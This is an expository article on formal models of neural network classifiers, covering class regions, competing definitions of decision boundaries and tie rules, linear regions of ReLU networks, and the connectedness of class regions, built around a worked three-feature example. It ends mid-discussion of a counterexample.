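# Decision regions and boundaries of neural network classifiers: formal models and provable explanations

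## How is a neural network modelled as a map from inputs to classes?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For example, it might sort images of handwritten digits into the ten digits, or patients' records into high or low risk of a heart attack. Many classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with coefficients that a training procedure adjusts on examples. A person can follow the arithmetic for one input, but it is much harder to say which inputs in general end up in which class, since there are usually far too many to try. Formal explainability is the branch of computer science that treats this as a mathematical question, regarding the classifier as a function and proving things about the sets of inputs that the function sends to each class. The recent work grew out of the independent efforts of two research teams (Marques-Silva,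 2022, *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*).

### Features, classes and regions

An input consists of features, the quantities that describe it. Each feature has a domain, the set of values it may take. A domain can be discrete, such as yes and no, or continuous, such as all real numbers from 0 to 4. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) also separates ordinal features such as age, whose values have an order, from categorical features such as blood group, whose values do not. The feature space is the product of the domains, D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₘ for m features. It contains every combination that takes one value from each domain, including combinations that nobody has observed.

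The model also includes a finite set of classes and a total classification function κ (kappa), which assigns exactly one class to every point in the feature space. Papers in the field usually write the model as a tuple of features, domains, feature space, classes and κ. An instance is a point together with the class that κ assigns to it.

A toy example from Marques-Silva illustrates this. The classifier decides whether an animal is a dolphin from four features: gills (yes or no), teeth (few or many), beak (yes or no) and length (3, 4 or 5). The feature space has 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 points. The classifier goes through a list of rules in a fixed order and uses the first that applies. If the animal has gills, it is not a dolphin; otherwise, if it has many teeth, it is a dolphin; otherwise, if its length is 4, it is not a dolphin; otherwise, it is a dolphin. An animal with no gills, few teeth,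 a beak and length 5 meets none of the first three conditions, so the last rule classifies it as a dolphin. That point and the class "dolphin" together form an instance.

Of the 24 points, ten receive the class "dolphin" and fourteen do not. These ten points form the class region of "dolphin", which is the set of all inputs that receive that class. Some papers call it the class space or decision region. A classification rule is a formula that is true of every point in one class region and of no point outside it. For dolphins, "no gills, and either many teeth or a length other than 4" is a classification rule. It omits the beak because the beak never affects the class. The shorter formula "no gills and many teeth" is true only of dolphins, but it misses four of them, so it is not a classification rule.

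The class regions partition the feature space, as Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) set out in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*. Every point lies in exactly one region, because κ is total and gives each point a single class. The regions of a partition must also be non-empty. Ignatiev and colleagues ensure this by requiring κ to be surjective, so that every class has at least one point. Marques-Silva requires only that κ not be constant, which is equivalent when there are two classes. Non-emptiness can be hard to check, because deciding whether a given neural network assigns any input to a given class is NP-complete, and no known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case.

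With 24 points, κ can be written out as a table. Ignatiev and colleagues compare this to a truth table in logic and note that it is infeasible for large feature spaces. For example, MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels per image. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, the table would need 2⁷⁸⁴ rows, a number with 237 digits. If even one feature is continuous, no finite table exists. Any general statement about a class region therefore has to come from the structure of the network.

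### Layers, scores and the largest score

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers, always in the same direction. The input layer holds the feature values. Each neuron in a hidden layer takes the outputs a₁, …, aₙ of the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, and adds a constant called the bias:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The neuron then outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), where ReLU stands for "rectified linear unit". Negative sums become zero and positive sums stay unchanged. A network whose hidden neurons all work this way is called a ReLU network. The 2026 paper *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* considers only ReLU networks, on the grounds that ReLU consists of two linear pieces and can therefore be represented by linear constraints. The logical encodings in later sections depend on this property.

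The output layer has one neuron for each class. Each neuron computes a weighted sum in the same way but applies no ReLU, and the result is the score, or logit, of its class. The network predicts the class with the largest score.

When two or more classes tie for the largest score, *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) chooses the lowest-numbered one. Without some such convention, κ would not be a function on the whole feature space, and the regions would not partition it, because the points where two regions meet would have no unique class.

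Some networks do not have one output per class. Marques-Silva gives an example with two features that can each be 0 or 1 and a single neuron that computes max(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, 0). The network predicts class 1 whenever the result is above zero, so it computes the logical "or" of its inputs. Replacing 0.5 with 0.3 changes some of the outputs, but all four inputs keep their class, so both networks define the same classifier κ.

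### The worked example

The network that will serve as the example from here on comes from Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, a tutorial for the 2026 conference on formal methods, FM. It has three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each a real number between 0 and 4, so the feature space is a cube. There are two hidden neurons and two classes, and all biases are zero:

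- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃)
- h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃)
- score of class 1 = h₁ − 4h₂
- score of class 2 = −h₁ + 4h₂

A tie goes to class 1.

This network is small enough that we can work out its class regions by hand. The score of class 2 is the negative of the score of class 1, so class 1 scores at least as high as class 2 exactly when its score is at least zero, which means h₁ ≥ 4h₂. The features are never negative, so neither is 2x₁ + x₃. The ReLU in h₁ therefore has no effect, and h₁ = 2x₁ + x₃ everywhere in the cube. The ReLU in h₂ requires two cases.

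- Suppose x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃. Then h₂ = 0, the condition becomes 2x₁ + x₃ ≥ 0, and this always holds. Every such input is in class 1.
- Suppose x₂ > x₁ + x₃. Then h₂ = x₂ − x₁ − x₃, and the condition is 2x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4x₂ − 4x₁ − 4x₃. Collecting terms gives 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂.

The inequality from the case x₂ > x₁ + x₃ also holds throughout the other case. If x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃, then 4x₂ ≤ 4x₁ + 4x₃, which is at most 6x₁ + 5x₃. So one inequality covers the whole cube: an input is in class 1 if and only if

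**6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂**

This is a classification rule for class 1, and its negation, 6x₁ + 5x₃ < 4x₂, is one for class 2. The input (1, 1, 3), to which later sections return, gives h₁ = 2 + 3 = 5 and h₂ = ReLU(−1 + 1 − 3) = 0. The scores are 5 and −5, and the class is 1. The inequality agrees, since 6 + 15 = 21 is well above 4. Some other inputs, for comparison:

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | h₁ | h₂ | Score of class 1 | Score of class 2 | 6x₁ + 5x₃ | 4x₂ | Class |
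|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 3) | 5 | 0 | 5 | −5 | 21 | 4 | 1 |
| (1, 4, 1) | 3 | 2 | −5 | 5 | 11 | 16 | 2 |
| (2, 3, 0) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 1 (tie) |
| (2, 3, 0.1) | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 12.5 | 12 | 1 |

In this example, one ReLU needed only one case and the other needed two, but trained networks rarely simplify this much. The heart-attack network of Labbaf and colleagues has 50 hidden neurons, which in principle gives 2⁵⁰ combinations of cases, about a quadrillion.

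### What the model leaves out

The function κ leaves out most of what people usually want to know about a classifier. Its definition does not include the training data, although training produces κ. The training data do influence the domains. Kolárik and colleagues assume that every continuous domain is an interval with finite endpoints, on the grounds that a network is trained on only a finite range of values and behaves unpredictably far outside it.

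κ also contains no information about how likely an input is. In the worked example, class 2 takes up 4/45 of the cube's volume, or about 9 percent. If real inputs mostly had a large x₂ and small values elsewhere, nearly all of them could still land in class 2. For explanations that hold with a certain probability, *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) has to introduce a distribution over the inputs separately.

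The map to classes also discards the network's confidence. During training, the last layer usually applies softmax, a function that turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one and are commonly read as probabilities. Kolárik and colleagues drop softmax because it preserves the order of the scores and so does not change which class has the highest one. Softmax would give class 1 a probability of about 0.99995 at (1, 1, 3) and about 0.73 at (2, 3, 0.1), but κ returns only "class 1" for both.

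Finally, the formal model does not specify which labels are correct. In the heart-attack example, the class region for high risk is the set of all patient records that the network labels high-risk, which may differ a good deal from the set of records of patients who are in danger. A proof about that region is therefore only about the network's behaviour, and checking whether its labels are medically accurate requires data from patients.

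### Importance scores, surrogate models and the case for proof

The best-known tools for explaining classifiers do not reason about class regions. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, builds a local surrogate, a simple model that approximates the classifier near a single input. It generates random variations of the input, runs the classifier on each, and fits a linear model with few terms to the results, giving more weight to the variations closest to the original. The coefficients of this linear model serve as the explanation. In the worked example, h₂ is zero close to (1, 1, 3), so a surrogate fitted to the score of class 1 with samples from there is 2x₁ + x₃, with no weight on x₂. This matches the score exactly near that point, but it is never negative in the cube, so the surrogate does not show that class 2 exists. Ribeiro and colleagues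 acknowledge the related limit that a faithful linear explanation may not exist where the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which gives each feature an importance score for one prediction. The scores are based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. For any subset of the features, SHAP considers the model's average output when those features keep their values and the rest vary. A feature's importance is the change in this average when the feature joins the subset, averaged over all the orders in which features could join. The results depend on the distribution of inputs, and for the worked example they can be calculated exactly if all points of the cube are equally likely. The score of class 1 averages 5⅓ over the cube and is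 5 at (1, 1, 3), and SHAP divides the difference of −⅓ into −2.14 for x₁, +0.40 for x₂ and +1.40 for x₃. Three features require eight averages, and each further feature doubles the count, so in practice SHAP estimates the values from samples, often assuming that the features are independent.

Better sampling would not remove every difficulty, because even exact SHAP scores can mislead. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two binary features whose output is always 1 when x₁ = 1, so at the input (1, 1) the value of x₁ alone fixes the output. The average output is 3/4 with neither feature known, 1 once x₁ is known, 5/4 once x₂ is known, and 1 with both known. Learning x₁ raises the average by 1/4 if it comes first and lowers it by 1/4 if it comes second, so its SHAP score is zero, while x₂ gets 0.25. The example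 is hand-made and does not show how often this happens with real models, but it does show that a user who reads an average effect as a guarantee can go badly wrong.

Some researchers want explanations that a computer can prove, mainly because samples leave open what happens between and beyond them. Marques-Silva points to a case in which the same explanation fitted both an approved and a declined bank loan. Researchers outside formal methods share this worry. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of importance-score methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that none is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A statement about a class region is either true or false, whatever the sample. In the worked example, if x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3, then 6x₁ + 5x₃ is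 21, while 4x₂ is at most 16 for any x₂ in its domain, so every such input is in class 1.

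## Where does one class region end and another begin?

In the worked example, the inequality 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂ splits the cube into two class regions, and the surface between them is the decision boundary. Researchers share this informal idea but formalize it in several ways. Some define the boundary by the classes of nearby inputs, while others define it as the set of inputs where the network's scores are equal. These definitions usually give the same boundary, but they can differ on a whole interval of inputs, which can determine whether a proof about a class region is correct.

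### Boundaries defined by nearby inputs

In topology, a point lies on the boundary of a set if every neighbourhood of the point contains a point in the set and a point outside it. The boundary point itself may or may not belong to the set. Labbaf and colleagues define the decision boundary as the union of the boundaries of all the class regions. This definition depends only on κ, so it also applies to classifiers without scores, such as lists of rules.

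Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, build the same set from pairs of classes. In their definition, an input x is on the boundary between classes i and j if, for every ε > 0, there is an input x′ closer to x than ε such that one of the two inputs is in class i and the other is in class j. This requires x itself to be in one of the two classes. Suppose the regions of classes 1, 2 and 3 meet at a point that belongs to class 1. The point is on the boundary between classes 1 and 2 and on the boundary between classes 1 and 3, but not on the boundary between classes 2 and 3, although both classes come arbitrarily close to it. The union of the boundaries over all pairs still contains the point.

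A third definition, from *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* (Wang, Powell and colleagues, 2022), partitions the feature space into pieces on which the class is constant and requires adjacent pieces to differ in class. One class can have several pieces. In the paper's version of the "exclusive or" function, a point in the unit square is in class 0 if both features reach their thresholds or neither does, so each class consists of two separate rectangles. If adjacent pieces could share a class, one could cut the class 1 region of the worked example along the plane x₁ = 2 and count the cut as a boundary.

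### Boundaries defined by tied scores

An equation is often easier to work with than infinitely many neighbourhoods. Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, define the boundary between two classes as the set of inputs where the two classes have equal scores. *IPGuard* (2019) defines the boundary as the points where the classifier cannot decide the label because at least two classes share the largest score. Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, use the same condition.

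Applying softmax to the scores does not move the boundary, since two classes have equal probabilities exactly when their scores are equal. However, a probability of 1/2 marks the boundary only if there are two classes. With ten classes, two can tie for first place at any probability between 1/10 and 1/2.

The scores of a ReLU network are continuous. If one class leads at x by some margin, a small enough change to x changes every score by less than half that margin. The same class then leads throughout a neighbourhood of x, so x is not on the topological boundary. The topological boundary is therefore contained in the set of ties for the largest score, which is contained in the set where at least two scores are equal. Both containments can be strict.

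### Ties where the class does not change

Consider a network with one real-valued feature x and two classes, where ties go to class 1:

- score of class 1 = ReLU(x − 1)
- score of class 2 = ReLU(−x − 1)

Above x = 1, only the first score is positive, so the class is 1. Below x = −1, only the second is positive, so the class is 2. From −1 to 1 both scores are zero, and the tie rule puts all these inputs in class 1. The scores are equal on the whole interval [−1, 1], but the class changes only at −1, so the topological boundary is that single point. The scores alone do not determine the class at x = 0, but every input within a distance of 1 has the same class.

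The tie rule also determines where the boundary is. If ties went to class 2 instead, the boundary would be the point 1. Lei and colleagues draw the label of a tied input at random from the tied classes. If the network made one independent draw for each input and then kept it, both classes would almost surely occur in every stretch of [−1, 1], however short, and the topological boundary would be the whole interval.

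*Persistent Classification* (2024) presents a neighbourhood-based definition and a tie-based definition as equivalent. For this network, the first gives the boundary as {−1} and the second as [−1, 1]. They would agree if the classifier returned every tied label and both labels counted, but the paper states the neighbourhood-based definition for a classifier that returns one label.

A point where two classes tie may not be a boundary point, even if it is the only tie. Suppose class 1 has the score ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, and class 2 always has the score 0. The scores tie only at x = 0. If ties go to class 1, every input is in class 1 and there is no boundary.

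Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*, proved a condition under which the definitions agree. They consider a ReLU network with one output F and a threshold t. One class has F < t, the other has F > t, and the boundary is the set where F = t. The network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided cells, with their faces, edges and corners also counted as cells, and F is linear on each cell. Their condition is that F is not constantly equal to t on any cell. The set F = t then cuts through every cell it meets, with larger values of F on one side and smaller values on the other. Every point where F = t therefore has both classes arbitrarily close to it, so the set F = t is the topological boundary of both regions.

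Since there are finitely many cells, only finitely many thresholds can violate the condition. For a network with two scores, F is the difference between them and t is 0. In the one-feature example, F is constantly 0 on [−1, 1], and 0 is the only threshold that violates the condition. Adding 0.1 to the score of class 1 shrinks the tie to the point −1.1, and subtracting 0.1 shrinks it to the point 1.1. Either change makes the definitions agree, but the two boundaries are 2.2 apart, so a tiny change to one bias determines the class of the inputs between them.

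Such cases are rare enough that some papers assume they don't occur. *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* (2023), for instance, considers only boundaries that are proper surfaces, neither empty nor filling a full-dimensional part of the space. A program that must give a correct answer for every network cannot make this assumption without checking it.

### Ties below the largest score

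With three or more classes, two scores can be equal while a third is higher. Suppose the scores of classes 1, 2 and 3 are x, −x and 1. Class 2 has the highest score when x is below −1, class 3 when x is between −1 and 1, and class 1 when x is above 1. The scores of classes 1 and 2 are equal at x = 0, which is inside the class 3 region. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) does not count such a point as part of an active decision boundary. It defines the boundary between two classes as the points where their scores are equal and no other class scores higher, and the full boundary as the union over all pairs. A classifier of the ten digits has 45 pairs of classes, some of which may contribute nothing because their regions never meet.

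The table compares the definitions on both one-feature examples.

| Definition | Scores ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(−x − 1) | Scores x, −x and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any two scores are equal | [−1, 1] | −1, 0 and 1 |
| Two scores are equal and largest | [−1, 1] | −1 and 1 |
| Topological boundary | −1 | −1 and 1 |
| Partition whose neighbours differ in class | −1 | −1 and 1 |

Karimi and colleagues' definition has no condition on third classes, but their algorithm for finding boundary points does. It starts from one input in each of the two classes and repeatedly halves the segment between them. If a midpoint falls in a third class, the search stops and returns "Fail". For the scores x, −x and 1, a search from −2 to 2 fails at its first midpoint, 0. The algorithm does not exclude flat ties, because it accepts a midpoint as soon as the two probabilities are nearly equal. With the scores ReLU(x − 1)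 and ReLU(−x − 1), the same search accepts x = 0, which is one unit away from the nearest change of class.

### Tie rules and the ownership of boundary points

The tie rule determines which region each boundary point belongs to. In *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023) give the usual convention for a network with a single output, which assigns outputs above the threshold to class 2 and those at or below it to class 1. They add that researchers sometimes study class regions without the boundary. Grigsby and Lindsey do this by defining both regions with strict inequalities, which leaves tied inputs without a class.

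Wang and colleagues count a boundary point only for the region that contains it, so each region's boundary depends on how ties are assigned. In the worked example, ties go to class 1, so the whole boundary belongs to class 1 and the boundary of class 2 is empty. The union of the regions' boundaries is the same as under the topological definition, because any point on a region's topological boundary has inputs of a class other than its own arbitrarily close to it, and therefore counts for the region that contains it.

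Tie rules can also distort measured accuracy. Lei and colleagues count a prediction as an error only if the correct label is missing from the set of tied labels. A network that gave every class the same score on every input would therefore have an error rate of zero, even though with ten classes, picking a label at random would be right only one time in ten. Trained networks are nowhere near this extreme, but the measure is reliable only when ties are rare.

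### The edge of the feature space

Neighbourhoods should contain only points of the feature space. In the worked example, the input (4, 0, 0) is at a corner of the cube, and all nearby inputs in the cube are in class 1. If the neighbourhoods also included points outside the cube, which are in no class, (4, 0, 0) would be on the boundary of the class 1 region, as would most of the cube's surface. Wang and colleagues avoid this by comparing a region only with the rest of its domain. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) likewise restricts the boundary to a given set of inputs.

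With this convention, the boundary of the worked example is the part of the plane 6x₁ + 5x₃ = 4x₂ that lies in the cube. Every point there is both a tie and a topological boundary point, because increasing x₂ by an arbitrarily small amount gives an input of class 2. Where x₂ is already 4, decreasing x₁ or x₃ does the same. This part of the plane is a triangle with corners (0, 0, 0), (8/3, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 16/5), and its edges lie on the faces x₃ = 0, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 4.

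A decision boundary typically ends at the edge of the feature space. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) shows that, for a ReLU classifier on a unit hypercube, each segment of the boundary either closes on itself or ends at the edge of the hypercube. In the worked example, the triangle and parts of three faces of the cube together enclose the class 2 region.

The choice of feature space also affects whether the definitions agree. In the worked example, both hidden neurons output zero whenever 2x₁ + x₃ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃, so both scores are zero. If the features could be any real numbers, these ties would fill an infinite wedge that includes the point (−1, −2, 0). The cube touches this wedge only at the origin, which is already on the plane. The tied points and the topological boundary are therefore the same set inside the cube, but not in the larger space.

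### Feature spaces with finitely many inputs

Under the topological definition, class regions in a finite feature space have no boundary. The usual topology on such a space is the discrete one, in which the set containing only a given point is a neighbourhood of that point. This neighbourhood contains only one input, so it cannot contain inputs of two classes. Using distances gives the same result. In the dolphin classifier, with "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0, any two different inputs are at least 1 apart, so no input has another within a distance of 1/2.

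Defining the boundary then requires choosing which inputs count as neighbours, for example those that differ in exactly one feature. A boundary input is one that has a neighbour in another class. An animal with no gills, few teeth, a beak and length 5 is a dolphin, and changing the length to 4 makes it a non-dolphin, so both inputs are on the boundary. By this definition, 22 of the 24 inputs are boundary inputs, including all ten dolphins, since adding gills always changes their class. The other two inputs have gills, few teeth and length 4, with or without a beak, and need two changes to become dolphins. If inputs that differ in two features also counted as neighbours, all 24 would be on the boundary. The boundary on a finite space can therefore include most or all of the inputs.

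Some feature spaces mix real-valued and categorical features. If a patient's record contains age as a real number and blood group as a category, each blood group has its own continuous space, which can have its own topological boundary. A change of blood group can change the class without crossing any of these boundaries. For images, researchers generally treat pixel values as real numbers. Karimi and colleagues search for the boundaries of MNIST classifiers in a 784-dimensional real space, which includes points that no image file can represent exactly.

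### Strict and non-strict inequalities in a proof

To prove that every input in a set is in class c, a verifier can search the set for an input outside class c. Labbaf and colleagues encode this search as a formula with parts for the network, the domains and the condition that the class is not c. The tie rule belongs in the last part. In the worked example, ties go to class 1, so an input is outside class 1 if class 2's score is strictly higher, and outside class 2 if class 1's score is higher or equal.

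Suppose that x₁ = 2 and x₃ = 0, so that the scores of classes 1 and 2, s₁ and s₂, tie at x₂ = 3. The table shows how the type of inequality used in the search affects two claims.

| Claim | Search condition | Search result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs with 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3 are in class 1 | s₂ > s₁ | nothing found | correctly proved |
| The same | s₂ ≥ s₁ | (2, 3, 0) | wrongly refuted |
| All inputs with 3 ≤ x₂ ≤ 4 are in class 2 | s₁ ≥ s₂ | (2, 3, 0) | correctly refuted |
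| The same | s₁ > s₂ | nothing found | wrongly proved |

A false proof is more serious than a false counterexample because it provides no input on which to check it, whereas running the network on a false counterexample easily exposes the error. With more than two classes, one formula may need both strict and non-strict inequalities. For example, if ties go to the lowest-numbered class, an input is outside class 2 of three when s₁ ≥ s₂ or s₃ > s₂.

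When the tie rule is unknown or random, the safe option is to use the non-strict inequality throughout, which means proving that class c scores strictly higher than every other class. The proof then holds under every tie rule, but it cannot cover tied inputs. In the worked example, this excludes only the triangle. For the network with scores ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(−x − 1), it excludes the whole interval [−1, 1], so the verifier could not prove even that the single input x = 0 is in class 1.

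## What shapes do the class regions of neural networks have?

The decision boundary in the worked example is a flat triangle. Every ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its decision boundary consists of flat pieces, though a large network can have very many of these. How the pieces join determines whether a class region is connected or split into separate parts, and how much of the region a single simple formula can describe.

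### Linear regions and the facets of the boundary

For any input, each hidden neuron of a ReLU network is either active, with a positive output, or inactive, with an output of zero. The list of these states is the input's activation pattern. For a fixed pattern, an active neuron outputs its weighted sum and an inactive one outputs zero, so every weighted sum in the network is a linear function of the features, possibly with a constant term. The inputs with a given pattern are therefore those that satisfy one linear inequality per neuron (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025, *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*). They form a polyhedron, a set with flat faces, and every score is linear on it.

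The two cases that gave us the class regions of the worked example correspond to its two linear regions, and the plane x₂ = x₁ + x₃ separates them:

| Part of the cube | h₂ | Score of class 1 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃ | inactive | 2x₁ + x₃ | always 1 |
| x₂ > x₁ + x₃ | active | 6x₁ − 4x₂ + 5x₃ | 1 or 2 |

The decision boundary runs through the second linear region and touches this plane only at the origin. At (1, 2, 1), which is on the plane, class 1 has a score of 3. Raising x₂ to 2.1 lowers the score to 2.6, whereas lowering x₂ leaves it at 3, so the score has a bend at the plane. The class stays the same until x₂ passes 2.75. Class 2 takes up 8/15 of the second linear region, and class 1 has the rest of it and all of the first.

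The same reasoning applies to any ReLU network. Within one linear region, an input belongs to class c if the score for c is higher than every other score, and each comparison is a linear inequality. The inputs in class c therefore form a polyhedron, which may lack some of its faces because of the tie rule. A class region is a finite union of such polyhedra. Unless two scores are equal throughout a linear region, the boundary between their classes lies in a single hyperplane there, so it can bend only where it enters another linear region.

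Some other designs have the same structure. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network applies a learned function of one variable along each connection. Schoots, Villani and uit de Bos (2025) show in *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks* that if these functions are piecewise linear, the whole network can be converted into a ReLU network that computes the same function.

### How many linear regions can there be?

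A network with n hidden neurons has at most 2ⁿ activation patterns, so it has at most 2ⁿ linear regions. A smaller bound often applies when there is only one hidden layer. Each neuron then switches along one hyperplane, which is a line if there are two features and a plane if there are three. The number of parts into which n hyperplanes can cut a d-dimensional space is at most

1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d),

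where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n neurons. For example, three lines cut the plane into at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 parts. A fourth line crosses the others at up to three points, which divide it into four segments. Each segment splits one part in two, so the total rises to 11.

When there are no more neurons than features, the formula gives the full 2ⁿ linear regions. The two neurons of the worked example produce 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 linear regions in unrestricted three-dimensional space, two of which extend into the interior of the cube. A single hidden layer with 100 neurons and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image as input could have 2¹⁰⁰ linear regions, about 10³⁰.

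Neurons in later layers can add more regions than a hyperplane would. Their inputs are piecewise linear functions of the network's input, so the surface where such a neuron switches on or off bends at the borders of the earlier regions. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, give an example with two features. Three first-layer neurons divide the plane into seven regions, and one second-layer neuron splits six of these in two, for a total of 13. A fourth straight line would give at most 11.

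### Enumerating the regions and their neighbours

Gaines and Bi list all the linear regions of a network by searching outwards from one input. The input's activation pattern gives the inequalities that define the polyhedron containing it. For each neuron, the algorithm solves a linear program (maximizing a linear function subject to linear inequalities) to check whether that neuron's inequality forms a face of the polyhedron. If it does, reversing the neuron's state gives the activation pattern of the region across that face. The search continues until it finds no new patterns.

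In the worked example, a search from (1, 1, 3) starts with h₁ active and h₂ inactive. Reversing h₂ leads to the region where x₂ > x₁ + x₃. Reversing h₁ would require 2x₁ + x₃ to be negative, which is impossible in the cube, so the search ends with two regions.

Stargalla and colleagues list several other approaches. Some divide the space recursively, one neuron's hyperplane at a time. Others count the regions in a bounded part of the space using mixed-integer programs, which combine linear inequalities with yes-or-no variables.

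To see how many regions trained networks have, Gaines and Bi trained small networks to separate three clusters of random points. With four features and 16 neurons in each hidden layer, the averages were:

| Hidden layers | Bound 2ⁿ | Linear regions | Neighbours per region | Estimated diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65,536 | 2,517 | 7.32 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 42,243 | 7.72 | 41.1 |
| 3 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | about 223,000 | 7.82 | 57.7 |
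| 4 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 624,000 | 7.85 | 76.4 |

The count for one layer matches the formula exactly (1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820). The deeper networks have far fewer than 2ⁿ regions, but enumerating them still takes a lot of computation. Networks with five features and four layers averaged about five million regions. At one linear program per neuron per region, a full search of such a network takes about 320 million linear programs.

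Two regions are neighbours if they share a face. Gaines and Bi proved that the average number of neighbours is at most 2d for any network width and depth, except for degenerate weights, which have probability zero. In a grid of equal cubes the average is also 2d, since a d-dimensional cube has 2d faces. The diameter is the largest number of faces that the shortest route between any two regions crosses. For a network with ℓ hidden layers of at most m neurons each, the diameter is at most (m + 1)^ℓ, regardless of the number of features. For the network in the last row of the table, this bound is 83,521, about a thousand times the estimated diameter.

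They also found that linear regions containing training data tend to have more neighbours than other linear regions. This held for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and Californian house prices. For the two image datasets they analysed only the last few layers, and for CIFAR-10 and the house prices they stopped the search at eight million regions. They studied only linear regions, so a short route between two inputs of the same class may still pass through other classes.

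### The difficulty of counting

The number of linear regions depends on the definition, and Stargalla and colleagues identify six in the literature that can give different counts. In one of their examples, a network with features x and y and six hidden neurons computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). It has seven activation patterns, but two of these occur only along rays, which leaves five polyhedra with an area. Merging neighbouring polyhedra that have the same linear function leaves three regions, on which the output is 0, −x and −y. The last of these spans 225 degrees, so it is not convex, and cutting it into two convex parts brings the count to four. Confusing the definitions has caused small errors, including an algorithm whose output does not match its own paper's definition of a region.

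Counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even for one hidden layer, which means it is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula. Deciding whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one region is easy, because one can group the neurons that switch along the same hyperplane and check whether their bends cancel. With two hidden layers, even this yes-or-no question is NP-complete under the four definitions that depend only on the function the network computes. With three or more, estimating the count to within any factor smaller than 2ᵈ + 1 is NP-hard.

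The proof for two hidden layers translates logical formulas into networks. Take the formula "not x₁, and either x₁ or x₂", which is true only when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1. The network computes one penalty for each condition, max(0, x₁) and max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). At points whose coordinates are 0 or 1, a penalty is 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails. The network also computes a term T that is 0 at these four points and negative everywhere else. Its output is

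max(0, T + 1/3 − the sum of the penalties).

The output is 1/3 at (0, 1) and zero outside a small square around that point, so the network has more than one linear region. An unsatisfiable formula would give a network whose output is zero everywhere, with only one region. A fast method for telling these two cases apart would therefore also quickly decide whether a given formula is satisfiable.

The same construction applies to class regions. If an output above zero means class 2, then some input belongs to class 2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. These are worst-case results, but Gaines and Bi found experimentally that complete enumeration is feasible for small networks with few features.

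### When is a class region connected?

A region is connected if a continuous path inside it joins any two of its points. Both class regions of the worked example are connected, because each is the part of a cube on one side of a plane. For larger networks, the best-known result is a theorem by Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*. Every class region is connected if the network meets three conditions:

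- **Width:** the first hidden layer has no more neurons than there are features, and no later hidden layer is wider than the one before it.
- **Rank:** the weight matrix of each hidden layer has full rank. Given the condition on width, this means that no neuron's weights are a linear combination of the weights of the other neurons in its layer.
- **Activation:** the activation function is continuous and strictly increasing, and takes every real value.

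The proof works backwards from the scores. The last hidden layer's outputs that give class c the highest score satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so they form a convex set. Undoing the activation keeps this set connected because the activation has a continuous inverse. Undoing the weighted sums also keeps it connected, because a full-rank layer that is no wider than its input can produce every output, and the inputs that lead to a given output form a point, a line or a larger flat space. Repeating these steps for each earlier layer shows that the set of features assigned to class c is connected.

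Leaky ReLU, which outputs z when z is positive and αz when z is negative (for some α between 0 and 1), satisfies the third condition. Ordinary ReLU does not, because it is constant for negative z and never outputs a negative number, so the theorem does not cover ordinary ReLU networks. The worked example meets the conditions on width and rank, but we had to compute its class regions to know that they are connected.

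Nguyen and colleagues also show that the conclusion can be false for ReLU. Their counterexample has two features, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two classes. Let p = max(0, x₁) and q = max(0, x₂). Working through the layers shows that class 1 has the higher score exactly when

p + q < 1 or q > 2p + 4.

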